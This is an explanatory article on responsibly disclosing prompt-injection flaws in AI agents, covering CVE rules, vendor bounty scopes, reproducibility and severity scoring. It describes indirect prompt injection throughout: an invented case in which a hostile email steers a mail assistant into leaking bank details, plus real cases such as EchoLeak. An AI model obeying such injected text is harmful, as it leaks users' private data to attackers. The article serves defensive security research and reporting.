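# Responsible disclosure of AI agent vulnerabilities: vendor fixes, advisories and the limits of patching prompt injection

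## AI agents, prompt injection and how software flaws are normally disclosed

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a browser, files, email or a command line, to carry out a task. Agents read a lot of text that their users did not write, and they act with their users' access, so an attacker who gets text in front of an agent can sometimes steer it. Security researchers have been reporting flaws of this kind to vendors since 2022, mostly following a procedure that the software industry developed over three decades for ordinary bugs. They tell the vendor privately, allow time for a fix, then publish. This procedure, called coordinated disclosure or responsible disclosure, works less well for agents than for most software.

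The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, uses the working definition of a system that pursues a goal for its user with external tools. This includes a chat assistant with access to a calendar, a browsing agent that fills in web forms and a coding agent that runs commands on a programmer's machine. The main security concern is that agents both read and act. A hostile web page that would make a plain chatbot give a bad answer can make an agent send, delete or buy something.

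### An assistant reads a hostile email

In an invented example, Dana, a bookkeeper, has an assistant agent that can search her work mailbox, open messages and send mail in her name. Overnight, a stranger sends her what looks like a routine query about an invoice. Further down, where Dana is unlikely to notice, the message tells the assistant to look for messages with bank details and forward them to an address outside the company. Dana never opens the message herself, but in the morning she asks the assistant to summarise her new mail. The assistant opens the stranger's message along with the rest, and its model receives Dana's request and the stranger's instructions as one run of text. If the model follows both, the assistant sends the stranger the bank details as well as giving Dana her summary.

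This is indirect prompt injection, in which an agent reads content with instructions hidden in it and follows them as if its user had given them. (In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system personally.) The attack on Dana has three parts. The first is the injected text, which is the stranger's instructions. The second is the capability it abuses, here the assistant's power to search the whole mailbox with Dana's permissions. The third is the exfiltration route, a path by which an attacker can get an agent to send data out, here ordinary outgoing mail to any address. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar breakdown that some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": exposure to untrusted content, access to private data and the ability to communicate externally. One proposal is never to give a single agent all three at once.

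Removing any one part stops this particular attack. If the company limits the assistant to mail from the past day, the assistant can't reach the bank details. It could still find them if the mail server delivered its messages only to an approved list, but it couldn't send them to the stranger. Under either limit, though, the model still follows the stranger's instructions, and a stranger who learns of the limit can ask for something else, such as a false summary of the invoice query.

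Removing the injected text is a more fundamental fix, provided it means more than deleting one email. Restricting the assistant to mail from known senders would have blocked this stranger's email, but criminals take over known senders' accounts, and colleagues forward emails from strangers. To fix the underlying problem, the vendor would need a model that never follows instructions it finds in an email. Many vendors and researchers doubt that today's language models can do this every time.

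The model's developer can train the model to resist injected text. The deployer, the organisation that runs an agent someone else built, can limit what the agent can access and where it can send data. Dana herself decides some of the permissions. These limits also make the agent less useful, since an assistant that can write only to approved addresses can't reply to a new customer.

### The ordinary process, step by step

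Suppose instead that Dana's mail program had an older kind of flaw and ran an attacker's code whenever it opened a certain malformed attachment. A researcher who discovered this could follow an established process for disclosing it.

Responsible disclosure starts with a private report from the researcher to the vendor. The researcher names the affected version, gives steps to reproduce the fault and explains what an attacker would gain. Some vendors run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports within a stated scope.

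The vendor's security staff then triage the report. They follow the steps to try to confirm the flaw, work out which versions have it and decide how urgent it is. They often rate its severity from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is based on fixed questions such as whether the attacker needs a password and whether the victim has to click on something. In the current versions, a score of 9.0 or above is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium and the rest is low. An organisation with hundreds of open flaws uses the scores to help decide which to fix first, but CVSS does not measure risk, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page. A flaw rated 9.8 in a program that nobody at Dana's company runs is no danger to that company. The scores also depend on what vendors reveal. Under the database's stated practice,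 its analysts assume the worst about missing details, so a flaw with no published explanation gets a 10.

While this goes on, the report stays secret for an agreed time, the disclosure window. Ninety days is common, partly because Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, holds vendors to that limit. Hard cases take longer, and the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in the design of computer processors stayed private for about seven months. Researchers and vendors have long argued over what should happen if the window ends before a fix is released. Usually, though, the vendor writes a patch, checks that the malformed attachment no longer does any harm and releases a new version of the program in time.

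The flaw also needs a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public identifier that security tools use to track it. The CVE Program authorises many organisations to assign these numbers, including vendors, open-source projects, bug bounty firms, research groups and national incident response teams. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, the organisation whose remit fits best, often the vendor, has the right of first refusal. If the flaw is already public and this organisation declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must judge whether a vulnerability exists. If it decides that one does, it has 72 hours from learning of the refusal to direct another organisation to assign a number.

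MITRE, the non-profit that also serves as the program's secretariat, assigns numbers as a last resort. It typically does so when the vendor has no numbering authority of its own, or when someone has successfully disputed a refusal to assign one. Researchers must still deal with the vendor themselves, because MITRE does not act as a go-between. MITRE also describes 2026 as a year of "substantial challenges" for everyone who produces or uses vulnerability data, largely because of what AI can now do.

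Numbering organisations should assign a number to a flaw whether or not a patch exists, because the number identifies the flaw rather than the fix. If the flaw never becomes public, the organisation that issued the number must withdraw it.

On the agreed day the vendor publishes an advisory, a public notice of what was wrong, who is affected and what they should do. The researcher often publishes a fuller account at the same time. A vendor that assigns its own CVE numbers must let anyone read its vulnerability notices without logging in.

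None of this protects Dana until someone installs the new version on her computer. Attackers also learn from the publication where to look, and they can attack anyone who hasn't updated yet. With online services, customers don't have to install anything because the vendor changes its own servers. This is quicker, but customers may never hear that there was a flaw.

The main alternative to coordinated disclosure is full disclosure, which means publishing the details of a flaw to everyone as early as possible. Its defenders point out that others may already have found the same flaw, so secrecy can leave users exposed to attackers who know about it. Users who hear of a flaw can also switch the product off or press the vendor for a fix. Opponents answer that most users can do little without a patch, while the published details help unskilled attackers who could not have worked them out alone.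 Coordinated disclosure draws on both approaches by giving the vendor time to fix the flaw but setting a deadline after which the details may be published. There is some evidence that such pressure works. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, cites earlier research in which disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up companies' patches. The older name for coordinated disclosure, "responsible disclosure", suggests that those who favor full disclosure are irresponsible, and Microsoft, where the term has its roots, later asked people to say "coordinated" instead.

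### The first reports, 2022 and 2023

Disclosure of prompt injection began in May 2022, when Preamble, a start-up that sells AI security tools, told OpenAI that text supplied as material for its language model GPT-3 could override the model's assigned task. According to the timeline in Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company wrote to OpenAI on 3 May, received confirmation within 30 minutes and sent more examples the next day. On 19 May it suggested ways to reduce the risk.

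Few outsiders noticed the problem until 11 September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3, given a sentence to translate, followed an instruction in the sentence instead. The next day the programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a form that expects a name or an address. Programmers prevent SQL injection by passing the commands and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture.

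On 15 September, Twitter users took over a GPT-3 bot that advertised remote jobs. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes hundreds of people trying the trick before the bot shut down. Preamble released its private report on 22 September. Jon Cefalu, who had found the flaw at Preamble, explained in a comment on the security blog Schneier on Security, under the post *Prompt injection extraction attacks against AI systems* (2022), that the issue had been all over the news that month and people were now using the attack in the wild. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, written for the security firm NCC Group, also says Cefalu reported the flaw in May and credits Goodside with making it public. However, Preamble had itself described the flaw in an academic paper days before the bot was hijacked.

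The report stayed private for 142 days, well past a ninety-day window, until other people found the same flaw. Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* attributes the outcome to the lack of a quick, easy fix. Preamble has a product to sell, but the September demonstrations support its central point, because the attack still worked, whatever OpenAI had done with the report.

In most of these early cases the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker is outside the conversation. They showed that hidden text on a web page could steer the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, for instance into giving wrong summaries. They also described the risk Dana faces from an assistant that reads hostile mail, has access to personal data and can send mail,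 and they pointed out that a hostile email could copy itself from mailbox to mailbox. To avoid harming anyone, they used local files and mock applications and planted nothing on public pages. The attacks took little skill, since the prompts often worked at the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes.

Greshake and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft, but they called it a "grey area" whether they had found an entirely new vulnerability, since it was already well known that prompts steer language models. They published the attack prompts with the paper because a clear-cut defence looked difficult at best, and they wanted users to know of the danger and other researchers to start working on it.

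### Where agents strain the process

Software flaws are normally disclosed on the assumption that they can be reproduced, are in one vendor's code and can be fixed with a patch. None of these assumptions is reliably true of flaws in AI agents.

Triage depends on repeating the researcher's steps and getting the same result. A malformed attachment either runs the attacker's code or doesn't, but a language model can respond differently to the same input on different runs, and the web pages or mailboxes it reads keep changing. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that they could not guarantee exact reproduction of their own attacks. If an injection works one time in ten and the attempts are independent, a vendor who tries it five times has about a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of never seeing it work. After ten tries, the chance is still about 35%. The vendor may then close a valid report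 as a false alarm.

Flaws can also be hard to reproduce because most consumer AI models run on the vendor's servers. Longpre and colleagues point out that users often can't see which version they are using, and that a flaw may stop reproducing once the vendor has changed something. A researcher whose attack no longer works may not know whether the vendor fixed the flaw or the last few attempts failed by chance. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw properly, they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location. Most of the reporting forms in the study asked only for the model's name, or left the rest to a free-text box.

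It can also be unclear whose flaw it is. Dana's assistant might combine one company's model, a second company's application and a third company's mail connector, with permissions that her employer chose. The same injected text may also work on several rival models, in which case the researcher has to notify each developer separately. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Researchers who had found flaws affecting several developers had asked Longpre's team where to send the report, and the answer was often several places.

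The CVE rules cover flaws that involve more than one company's products, but they are hard to apply to agents. When a product is vulnerable because it relies on another product's functions, the CVE Program asks whether there is a secure way to use those functions. If there is, each product that uses them insecurely gets its own CVE number, and if there isn't, one number covers them all. When in doubt, the products should get separate numbers. For Dana's assistant, somebody would have to decide whether anyone can safely let a language model read strangers' mail and act on a user's behalf, and the field is still arguing about roughly that question.

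Finally, a patch may fix less than it seems to. Dana's vendor could restrict outgoing mail to an approved list. If the list works, it stops this attack, but the model remains as easy to steer as before. The vendor could also train the model to resist emails like the stranger's, or add a detector for them, but the stranger could then rewrite the email and try again. Greshake and colleagues had already seen this pattern with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its trained restrictions, and compared the fixes to a game of Whack-A-Mole.

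It isn't obvious how to record a reworded attack that works after a fix. Under the CVE Program's rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detector should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the detector is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific fault of its own. But an organisation that assigns CVE numbers may treat what an incomplete fix leaves behind as a new vulnerability, and it must not decide solely on the basis that the product is AI. A researcher who gets past Dana's detector with a reworded email may therefore have found a new vulnerability, the remains of an old one, or something the rules don't count as a vulnerability.

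## Deciding whether a finding is a vulnerability and where to report it

A researcher who gets past a detector still has to decide how to classify the result, because vendors sort reports before they judge them. A security flaw gives someone data or control they have no right to. In a model-safety problem, the model produces something its developer trained it to refuse. Expected behaviour is something the vendor knows the product does and has chosen to accept. At large vendors, the label affects which team reads the report, how much the vendor pays and sometimes whether the researcher may talk about it.

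If a stranger's email makes a user's assistant forward bank details, most vendors will call that a security flaw. If the email only makes the assistant swear in its summary, the problem is one for the people who train the model. If the user had turned off every confirmation before the assistant deleted a folder, the vendor might answer that this was the user's choice. Anthropic has a similar rule for its coding agent, Claude Code, which has a mode that lets it edit files without asking. If other software on the machine then runs those files, Anthropic holds the user who turned on the mode responsible and does not count the result as a vulnerability.

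### What 264 vendors accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) of the University of Edinburgh examined how 264 AI vendors make these distinctions. They took the companies from product lists published by Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for their reporting rules on company websites, bug bounty platforms and search engines. They found 168 policy documents, 48 of which mentioned AI flaws. They sorted the relevant passages by theme, and two researchers worked independently on a sample of 100 to check that they agreed. They also compared archived versions of the policies to see how the rules had changed up to August 2025.

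Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reports, not even a security email address. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% took reports without paying, and the rest gave only a contact address. Only 18% of vendors mentioned AI flaws, compared with 48% of those that provide models.

The figures on scope come from far fewer policies. Piao and colleagues found 14 mentions of prompt injection, and 10 of them (71%) put it in scope. Jailbreaks were in scope in 3 of 11 mentions (27%), and hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, in 1 of 7 (14%, although the paper's introduction gives 17%). These percentages are shares of mentions, so only about ten of the 264 vendors explicitly accepted prompt injection.

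Policies put findings in scope more often when they named a result instead of a technique. All nine mentions of unauthorised access to data were in scope, as were all eight mentions of authorisation failures. The attack on Dana is both a prompt injection and unauthorised access to a mailbox, and it would help to use the second description in the report's title.

Vendors that excluded AI flaws gave reasons that a researcher can sometimes answer in advance. Eight vendors wanted a demonstrable security impact and seven regarded the behaviour as expected. Five objected that such findings don't reproduce, four considered the risk low, and two said they couldn't patch the problem.

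Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three groups: 46 proactive, 115 silent and 103 restrictive. The "restrictive" label is a little misleading, because it covers the 96 companies with no reporting channel and only seven that refuse AI reports. Silent vendors may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, has a policy that never mentions them, yet it has patched an injection that let an attacker run code. Eight of the proactive vendors, including OpenAI at the time, sent AI reports to a separate channel that offered no reward.

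The study's dates seem less reliable than its counts. It lists the software company Asana as accepting "prompt injection" in 2020, two years before Willison proposed the name.

### The rules at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft

OpenAI used to argue that model security issues didn't suit a bug bounty because they couldn't be fixed directly as standalone flaws. In March 2026 it opened a second bounty for safety and abuse problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities. OpenAI accepts reports of third-party prompt injection if, at least half the time, the attacker's text takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information (OpenAI, 2026). Staff can move reports between the safety and security bounties, so a report sent to the wrong one can still reach the right one.

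The 50% rule saves the triage team from reviewing many attacks that worked once, but it is a poor measure of danger because an attacker can try repeatedly. If a stranger sends Dana four emails, each with an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. OpenAI may still consider other findings case by case if they show a direct path to user harm and a specific remedy.

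Google's AI bug bounty, launched in October 2025, also starts from the effect on the victim. *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists impacts that include changes to a victim's account or data, leaks of sensitive information without the user's approval, and lasting manipulation of the victim's AI environment. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* reports that Google's examples include an indirect prompt injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker.

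Google excludes jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and that preventing them completely may be infeasible. The *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, from an earlier Google programme, make a similar distinction between security vulnerabilities, which need a fix, and abuse risks, which often come with useful features and are handled by limiting exploitation at scale, usually without removing the feature. Prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into either category, because Google would want to keep a feature such as mail search, but a stranger who can use it through an injected prompt has found a loophole.

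Anthropic limits its main bounty to "infrastructure and code". Issues with model content and responses, including jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, are out of scope and have a separate email address for reports. The policy, last changed in May 2026, doesn't mention prompt injection. Presumably an injection that gets Claude Code to run a command without the required permission counts as a code flaw, because Anthropic welcomes reports of ways around the permission prompt. It warns, however, that it will close many of these reports as duplicates while it works on a broader repair. An injection that only changes the wording of an answer probably doesn't count. For many findings between these two cases, the researcher has to argue that the problem is a code flaw.

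Microsoft has a separate severity table for flaws in AI systems. Piao and colleagues found more AI-related changes in its rules than in any other vendor's, mostly to how it assesses reports and what it pays for them. Microsoft also defines some AI flaws by whether they are repeatable. For one class of attack, it asks for an input that leads to a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output".

The simplest test comes from 0DIN, a Mozilla bug bounty that takes reports about several companies' products. Its *Program Scope* classifies an injection as an application flaw if the attacker can use it to read, write or execute something without authorisation, and groups it with jailbreaks if it changes only the model's output.

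### What the label is worth

A researcher can earn much more from OpenAI for a security flaw than for a safety problem. The company pays up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones, which bonuses can raise to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Its safety bounty pays at most $7,500. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a report earns that amount only if it describes a severe, consistently reproducible issue and recommends clear steps to address it.

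SecurityWeek reported that Google's highest rewards at launch were $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product and $15,000 for extracting sensitive data. The $30,000 figure in OODA Loop's headline probably includes bonuses.

At Anthropic, a jailbreak can earn more than a prompt injection. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which is separate from its main bounty, pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets past the filters guarding against help with biological weapons. A universal jailbreak is one that works across a wide range of questions. Researchers must apply to join this program. In the main bounty, a report that leads Anthropic only to update its documentation earns $100, at the company's discretion. Awards for prompt injections can be just as small. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept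 quiet* reports that Anthropic paid $100 and GitHub paid $500 for flaws in agents that work on code.

Bounty teams have also become harder to reach, because AI makes it easy to write plausible reports of flaws that don't exist. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Google has stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme for the same reason (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Anthropic requires a working demonstration with every submission. This is difficult for an honest researcher whose attack works only one time in five, because when the attack fails, the report looks just like an invented one.

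Many policies also contain a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't. The promise matters because testing an agent can involve bypassing access controls, which may be illegal without the owner's permission.

Anthropic offers safe harbour for good-faith research and reserves the right to decide what counts as good faith. Researchers must not compromise other people's accounts, go further than they need to prove the flaw, or keep any data they come across. They also agree not to tell any third party about the flaw until Anthropic gives written permission. The jailbreak scheme is stricter, with a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks Anthropic has already dealt with.

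In an older version of its bounty rules, OpenAI promised safe harbour for research on model issues, even though it paid nothing for most of them. The newer safety bounty follows the security bounty's rules with some additions, so researchers should check the wording in force when they test. A vendor's promise not to sue doesn't bind other companies whose systems are involved in the test, such as the one that runs the mail server. OpenAI requires researchers to follow those companies' terms as well as its own when they test agents connected to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections.

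### Whether every successful injection needs a private report

Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent-security firm Zenity, thinks much of this effort is misdirected. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025), he argues that private reporting makes sense when a vendor can use the quiet period to fix the flaw, but that prompt injection has no such fix. When the vendor blocks one prompt, somebody finds another, often on the same day. Meanwhile, customers lower their guard because the vendor has called the problem fixed.

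On this view, customers need to know how much power the vendor has given the agent, because an attacker who takes it over can do anything it could do for its user. Every vendor trades some safety for usefulness, and a successful injection shows the trade it has made. Bargury would therefore treat injections like malware. Defenders share the hash of each new virus, a short fingerprint of the file, as soon as they can. They don't privately report the virus to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows, or claim that malware is "fixed" because one hash is on a blocklist. He thinks private disclosure is appropriate when a vendor has made a risky choice without realising it, but then the report should be about the agent's architecture, not one prompt.

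I'm wary of relying too heavily on the comparison with malware. Researchers can share a malware file's hash, which lets defenders recognise the file without receiving a copy. Injected text has no equivalent, because an attacker can change a few words, which changes the hash but may leave the attack working. To share an injection usefully, a researcher has to publish either the text itself, which anyone can then copy into an email, or a description of the method. Greshake and colleagues accepted this risk when they published their prompts in 2023, but far fewer agents could send email or spend money then.

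The opposing view is that a flaw that causes harm is a vulnerability, whatever the mechanism. As Piao and colleagues put the case, a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it works through a database or a language model, and the vendor should pay for the report and fix the leak either way. OpenAI's policy on CVE numbers (OpenAI, 2025) starts from a similar position. It covers flaws that could compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability (roughly, who can read the data, who can change it and whether the service runs), but excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations. Most vendors (82%) have no rules specific to AI. Piao and colleagues suggest that these vendors share the view that the mechanism doesn't matter, but some may lack such rules because they have never considered the question.

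The two positions often lead to the same report. Under either, the researcher would spend little time on the wording of the stranger's email and explain that Dana's assistant can search her whole mailbox and send mail anywhere. The positions disagree when a vendor won't change this, and some vendors do decline because customers bought the assistant for those abilities. Someone who looks only at the harm will say that the flaw is still open. Bargury would answer that the vendor has made its choice, and that further secrecy only stops customers from deciding for themselves.

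The value of a private report depends largely on whether the vendor can prevent the harm without ruining the product. If the vendor can restrict outgoing mail, for example, a private report gives it time to protect Dana, even if attackers will always be able to steer the model. Bargury's argument is much more convincing when the vendor can respond only by blocking one more phrase.

### One report for several companies

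Many researchers never reach this argument because they don't know where to send a report. Longpre and colleagues found that many were unaware of the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic. Even fewer knew of coordinators such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps when a flaw affects several companies. They also compared 12 reporting systems and found that only 3 allowed anonymous reports. They saw little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

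They also built their own reporting system, FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 people from 32 organisations. It is an open-source web form that accepts any kind of AI flaw, so reporters don't have to work out a vendor's scope first. The form starts by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question ends the submission and brings up guidance on which authorities to contact, since possessing such material can be illegal, even as evidence. The other two answers determine which questions come next. Dana's flaw was found in testing before anyone exploited it, so a report on a flaw like it would answer no to harm and yes to possible misuse, and the form would go on to ask about attackers. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30.

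FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients, such as developers, coordinators and incident databases, based on the products the reporter has named. With the reporter's agreement, it sends the file to all of them at once. Reporters can also download the file and send it themselves. By default the system keeps no copy, which reduces the danger, acknowledged by Longpre and colleagues, that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

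Sending the same report to every vendor can conflict with their terms. Anthropic lets researchers report similar flaws to other companies, but not share details of the flaw in its own systems without permission. A single report describing the same weakness in Claude and two rival products could break that rule if it were sent to the rivals. Writing a separate version for each company would avoid this but be less convenient. A vendor can still rule a well-made report out of scope.

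There is little evidence yet on how well FLARE-AI works. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the team fixed the unclear terms and missing options the researchers complained about. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether the system brings in more reports or speeds up triage.

### Sorting three findings

Vendors' rules differ, but they turn on much the same facts. A researcher can work through them in this order:

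1. Who wrote the text that steered the agent, and who suffers from the result? If both are the same person, the finding is probably a jailbreak.
2. Did the agent do anything beyond writing a reply, such as reading, changing, sending or running something without permission?
3. How often does the attack work on accounts the researcher owns?
4. What could a company change to prevent the harm, and has it already documented the behaviour as accepted?
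5. Which company controls that part of the system, and what are its current rules on scope, testing and publication?

Suppose a hidden line in a newsletter makes Dana's assistant end its summary with a limerick. An outsider wrote the line, but the assistant hasn't sent or changed anything, or shown her anything private. OpenAI's safety bounty requires a harmful action or a leak, and 0DIN would class this as a model issue. The researcher should use the vendor's feedback form for model behaviour and expect no payment.

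Before filing the finding there, though, the researcher should consider what more harmful hidden text could do. If it can make the assistant give the wrong account number for a supplier, Dana may pay a thief. A rule that sorts findings by whether the agent took an action would group this with the limerick, because the assistant has still only produced text. The report should describe the fraud and ask the vendor to judge it by the loss to the user.

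Deciding where to report a leak of private data is easier. Suppose a stranger's email makes the assistant forward bank details in seven out of ten tries, all between the researcher's own test mailboxes. The report goes first to the assistant's maker, which controls which messages the assistant can open and where it can send mail. If Dana's employer had given the assistant wider access than the maker recommends, the employer needs to know too. The report should lead with the unauthorised access to the mailbox, then explain the capability and the exfiltration route, with the email as one example. The leak fits the description of a hijacked agent in OpenAI's safety bounty and Google's category for data leaks. At Anthropic, the researcher would need to show that the fault is in the agent's code or permissions, because a complaint about the model's response would be out of scope.

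Finally, suppose that hidden text in a shared document makes assistants from three companies send out the contents of other files. The researcher first needs to find out what the products have in common. If they all use the same file connector, its maintainer may be able to stop the leak for everyone. If they share a model, the researcher should tell its developer and all three product makers, because each product maker can limit what its own assistant sends. If they share only a similar design, each company has its own flaw to fix. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward relevant reports to the model's provider or disclose whose models they use, but a researcher can't count on vendors to do either.

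The researcher can send three separate reports, by hand or through FLARE-AI, or ask the CERT Coordination Center to help. The researcher should tell each company that others have the same problem, but leave out details that another company's terms protect. The researcher should also state any plans to publish and propose a single disclosure date for all three, because the first advisory will show attackers what to try on the other two products.

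## Writing a reproducible report and scoring its severity

Whichever company receives the report on Dana's assistant, its triage team will want to see the attack work. For an ordinary flaw, a version number and a list of steps are usually enough. An agent given the same steps can leak data in one session and refuse in another session of the same product.

In early 2026, Permiso, a security firm that sells protection for AI agents, found that an attack on Microsoft's Copilot gave different results depending on how the user asked for a summary. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* describes emails with hidden text that made Copilot add a fake security alert to its summary. A user who clicked the link in the alert could send recent messages from Teams, Microsoft's chat program, to an attacker. Copilot in Teams followed the hidden text most readily, the Copilot pane in Outlook was usually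 more cautious, and Outlook's Summarize button gave mixed results. A tester who had read only that "Copilot" was vulnerable might have tried the pane, seen a refusal and closed the report.

Permiso sent its report, with demonstrations, on 23 January. Microsoft arranged a call to go through the reproduction steps, and Permiso supplied more test cases for all three interfaces on 27 January. Permiso says Microsoft reproduced the behaviour the next day. Microsoft's public record of the flaw, republished in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), confirms that an attacker could obtain information through Copilot and lists 20 affected apps, but does not include a success rate.

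### What to record

For the attack on Dana's assistant, the researcher might fill in the following:

| What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Product and interface | Chat pane beside the inbox, web version, with any version number shown |
| Model | Name shown in the settings, or "not shown" |
| Date and time | Start of each attempt, with the time zone |
| Settings | Defaults, under which the assistant sends mail without asking |
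| Connected tools | Mail search, reading and sending; no calendar or file storage |
| User's request | The exact words, typed into a new conversation |
| Injected content | The complete email, saved as a file |
| Attempts and successes | 7 successes in 10 attempts |
| Data reached | Invented bank details from a three-month-old message |
| Logs | Conversation IDs, the assistant's tool calls and the mail that arrived outside |

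The times matter because an online service may have no version number that outsiders can see. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, let a stranger's email extract a company's internal data. In its CVE record, reproduced by GCVE (2025), the affected version is a dash. The date and conversation ID are the best substitutes, since the vendor may be able to use them to look up which model and filters handled the attempt.

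The count is only useful if the researcher settles the wording of the email first and then reports every attempt, including the failures. Otherwise, ten reported successes may have come from two hundred attempts. Each attempt needs a new conversation so that nothing carries over from the last one. The researcher should also decide beforehand what counts as a success. A confirmation from the assistant doesn't prove that it forwarded the bank details, so the safest test is whether they arrive in the outside mailbox. A few runs without the injected text will show whether the assistant forwards bank details anyway.

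The vendor can use an attack's success rate to work out how many times to try it. If an attack works with probability p and the attempts are independent, a tester needs ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) attempts, rounded up, for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. That is three attempts for an attack that works 70% of the time, nine at 30% and 29 at 10%.

But ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the rate. If seven succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 35% to 93%. A researcher who needs to show that an attack works at least half the time, as OpenAI's safety bounty requires, would do better with 50 attempts. If 35 of them succeed, the interval narrows to about 55% to 82%.

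### When the attack stops working

The same email may do nothing a week later. Without telling anyone, the vendor may have replaced the model, changed a filter on its servers or put the researcher's account into a trial of a new feature. Changes in the researcher's mailbox can also be the cause, because an assistant that searches for relevant messages may no longer open the hostile one after fifty newer ones have arrived.

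EchoLeak shows how a report can go out of date while the vendor is still working on a fix. According to Reddy and Gujral (2025), Aim Labs, the research team at the security firm Aim Security, reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft made its first fixes in April and fully fixed the flaw in May. The attack chained several weaknesses, so a change to any one of them could have stopped it while the others remained open. A report on an attack like this should document each weakness separately, with its own evidence, so that a triage team that finds one closed will still check the rest.

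Dated logs also help show whether the researcher was wrong or the product has changed. If an attack that used to work seven times in ten now fails ten times in a row, something has probably changed, but ten straight failures would be unremarkable for an attack that worked only one time in ten. A vendor that keeps old versions of its model can rerun the attack on the version in use at the time of the report.

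### Showing the harm with dummy data

Vendors want proof that an attack reaches private data, and researchers have to supply it without touching anyone's real data. An older version of Microsoft's Copilot bounty told researchers to avoid harming customers' data and privacy. It paid $4,000 to $30,000, depending partly on the quality of the report.

The researcher can test Dana's assistant by opening two test accounts and playing both Dana and the stranger. The researcher invents bank details with a different number for each attempt, so any details that leak can be traced to the attempt that leaked them. The test mailbox should contain no real mail, because an agent may send more than the injected text specified. Its address book should list only accounts the researcher owns, in case the agent forwards the hostile email to everyone in it.

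Dummy data can also show how far the agent's access extends. The researcher might put one invented record in an old email, another in a shared folder and a third in a file belonging to a second test user. If the agent sends out all three, the researcher doesn't need to open any real data.

Whether the attacker can choose what to steal also affects the severity score, so it is worth testing. Under the CVSS 3.1 specification from FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, the loss of confidentiality is low if the attacker has no control over what leaks. It is high if everything leaks, or if the attacker obtains something whose exposure does direct, serious damage, such as an administrator's password.

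### EchoLeak's score, worked through

A CVSS 3.1 base score depends on eight questions. Microsoft published its answers for EchoLeak as a string of initials, which begins with AV:N because the attack vector is the network. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the National Vulnerability Database, answered two of the questions differently. GCVE shows both sets of answers:

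| Question | Microsoft | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector: from where can the attacker strike? | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| Attack complexity | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| Privileges the attacker needs | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| User interaction | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Scope: does the damage cross a security boundary? | Changed | Unchanged |
| Loss of confidentiality | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
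| Loss of integrity | Low (0.22) | None (0) |
| Loss of availability | None (0) | None (0) |

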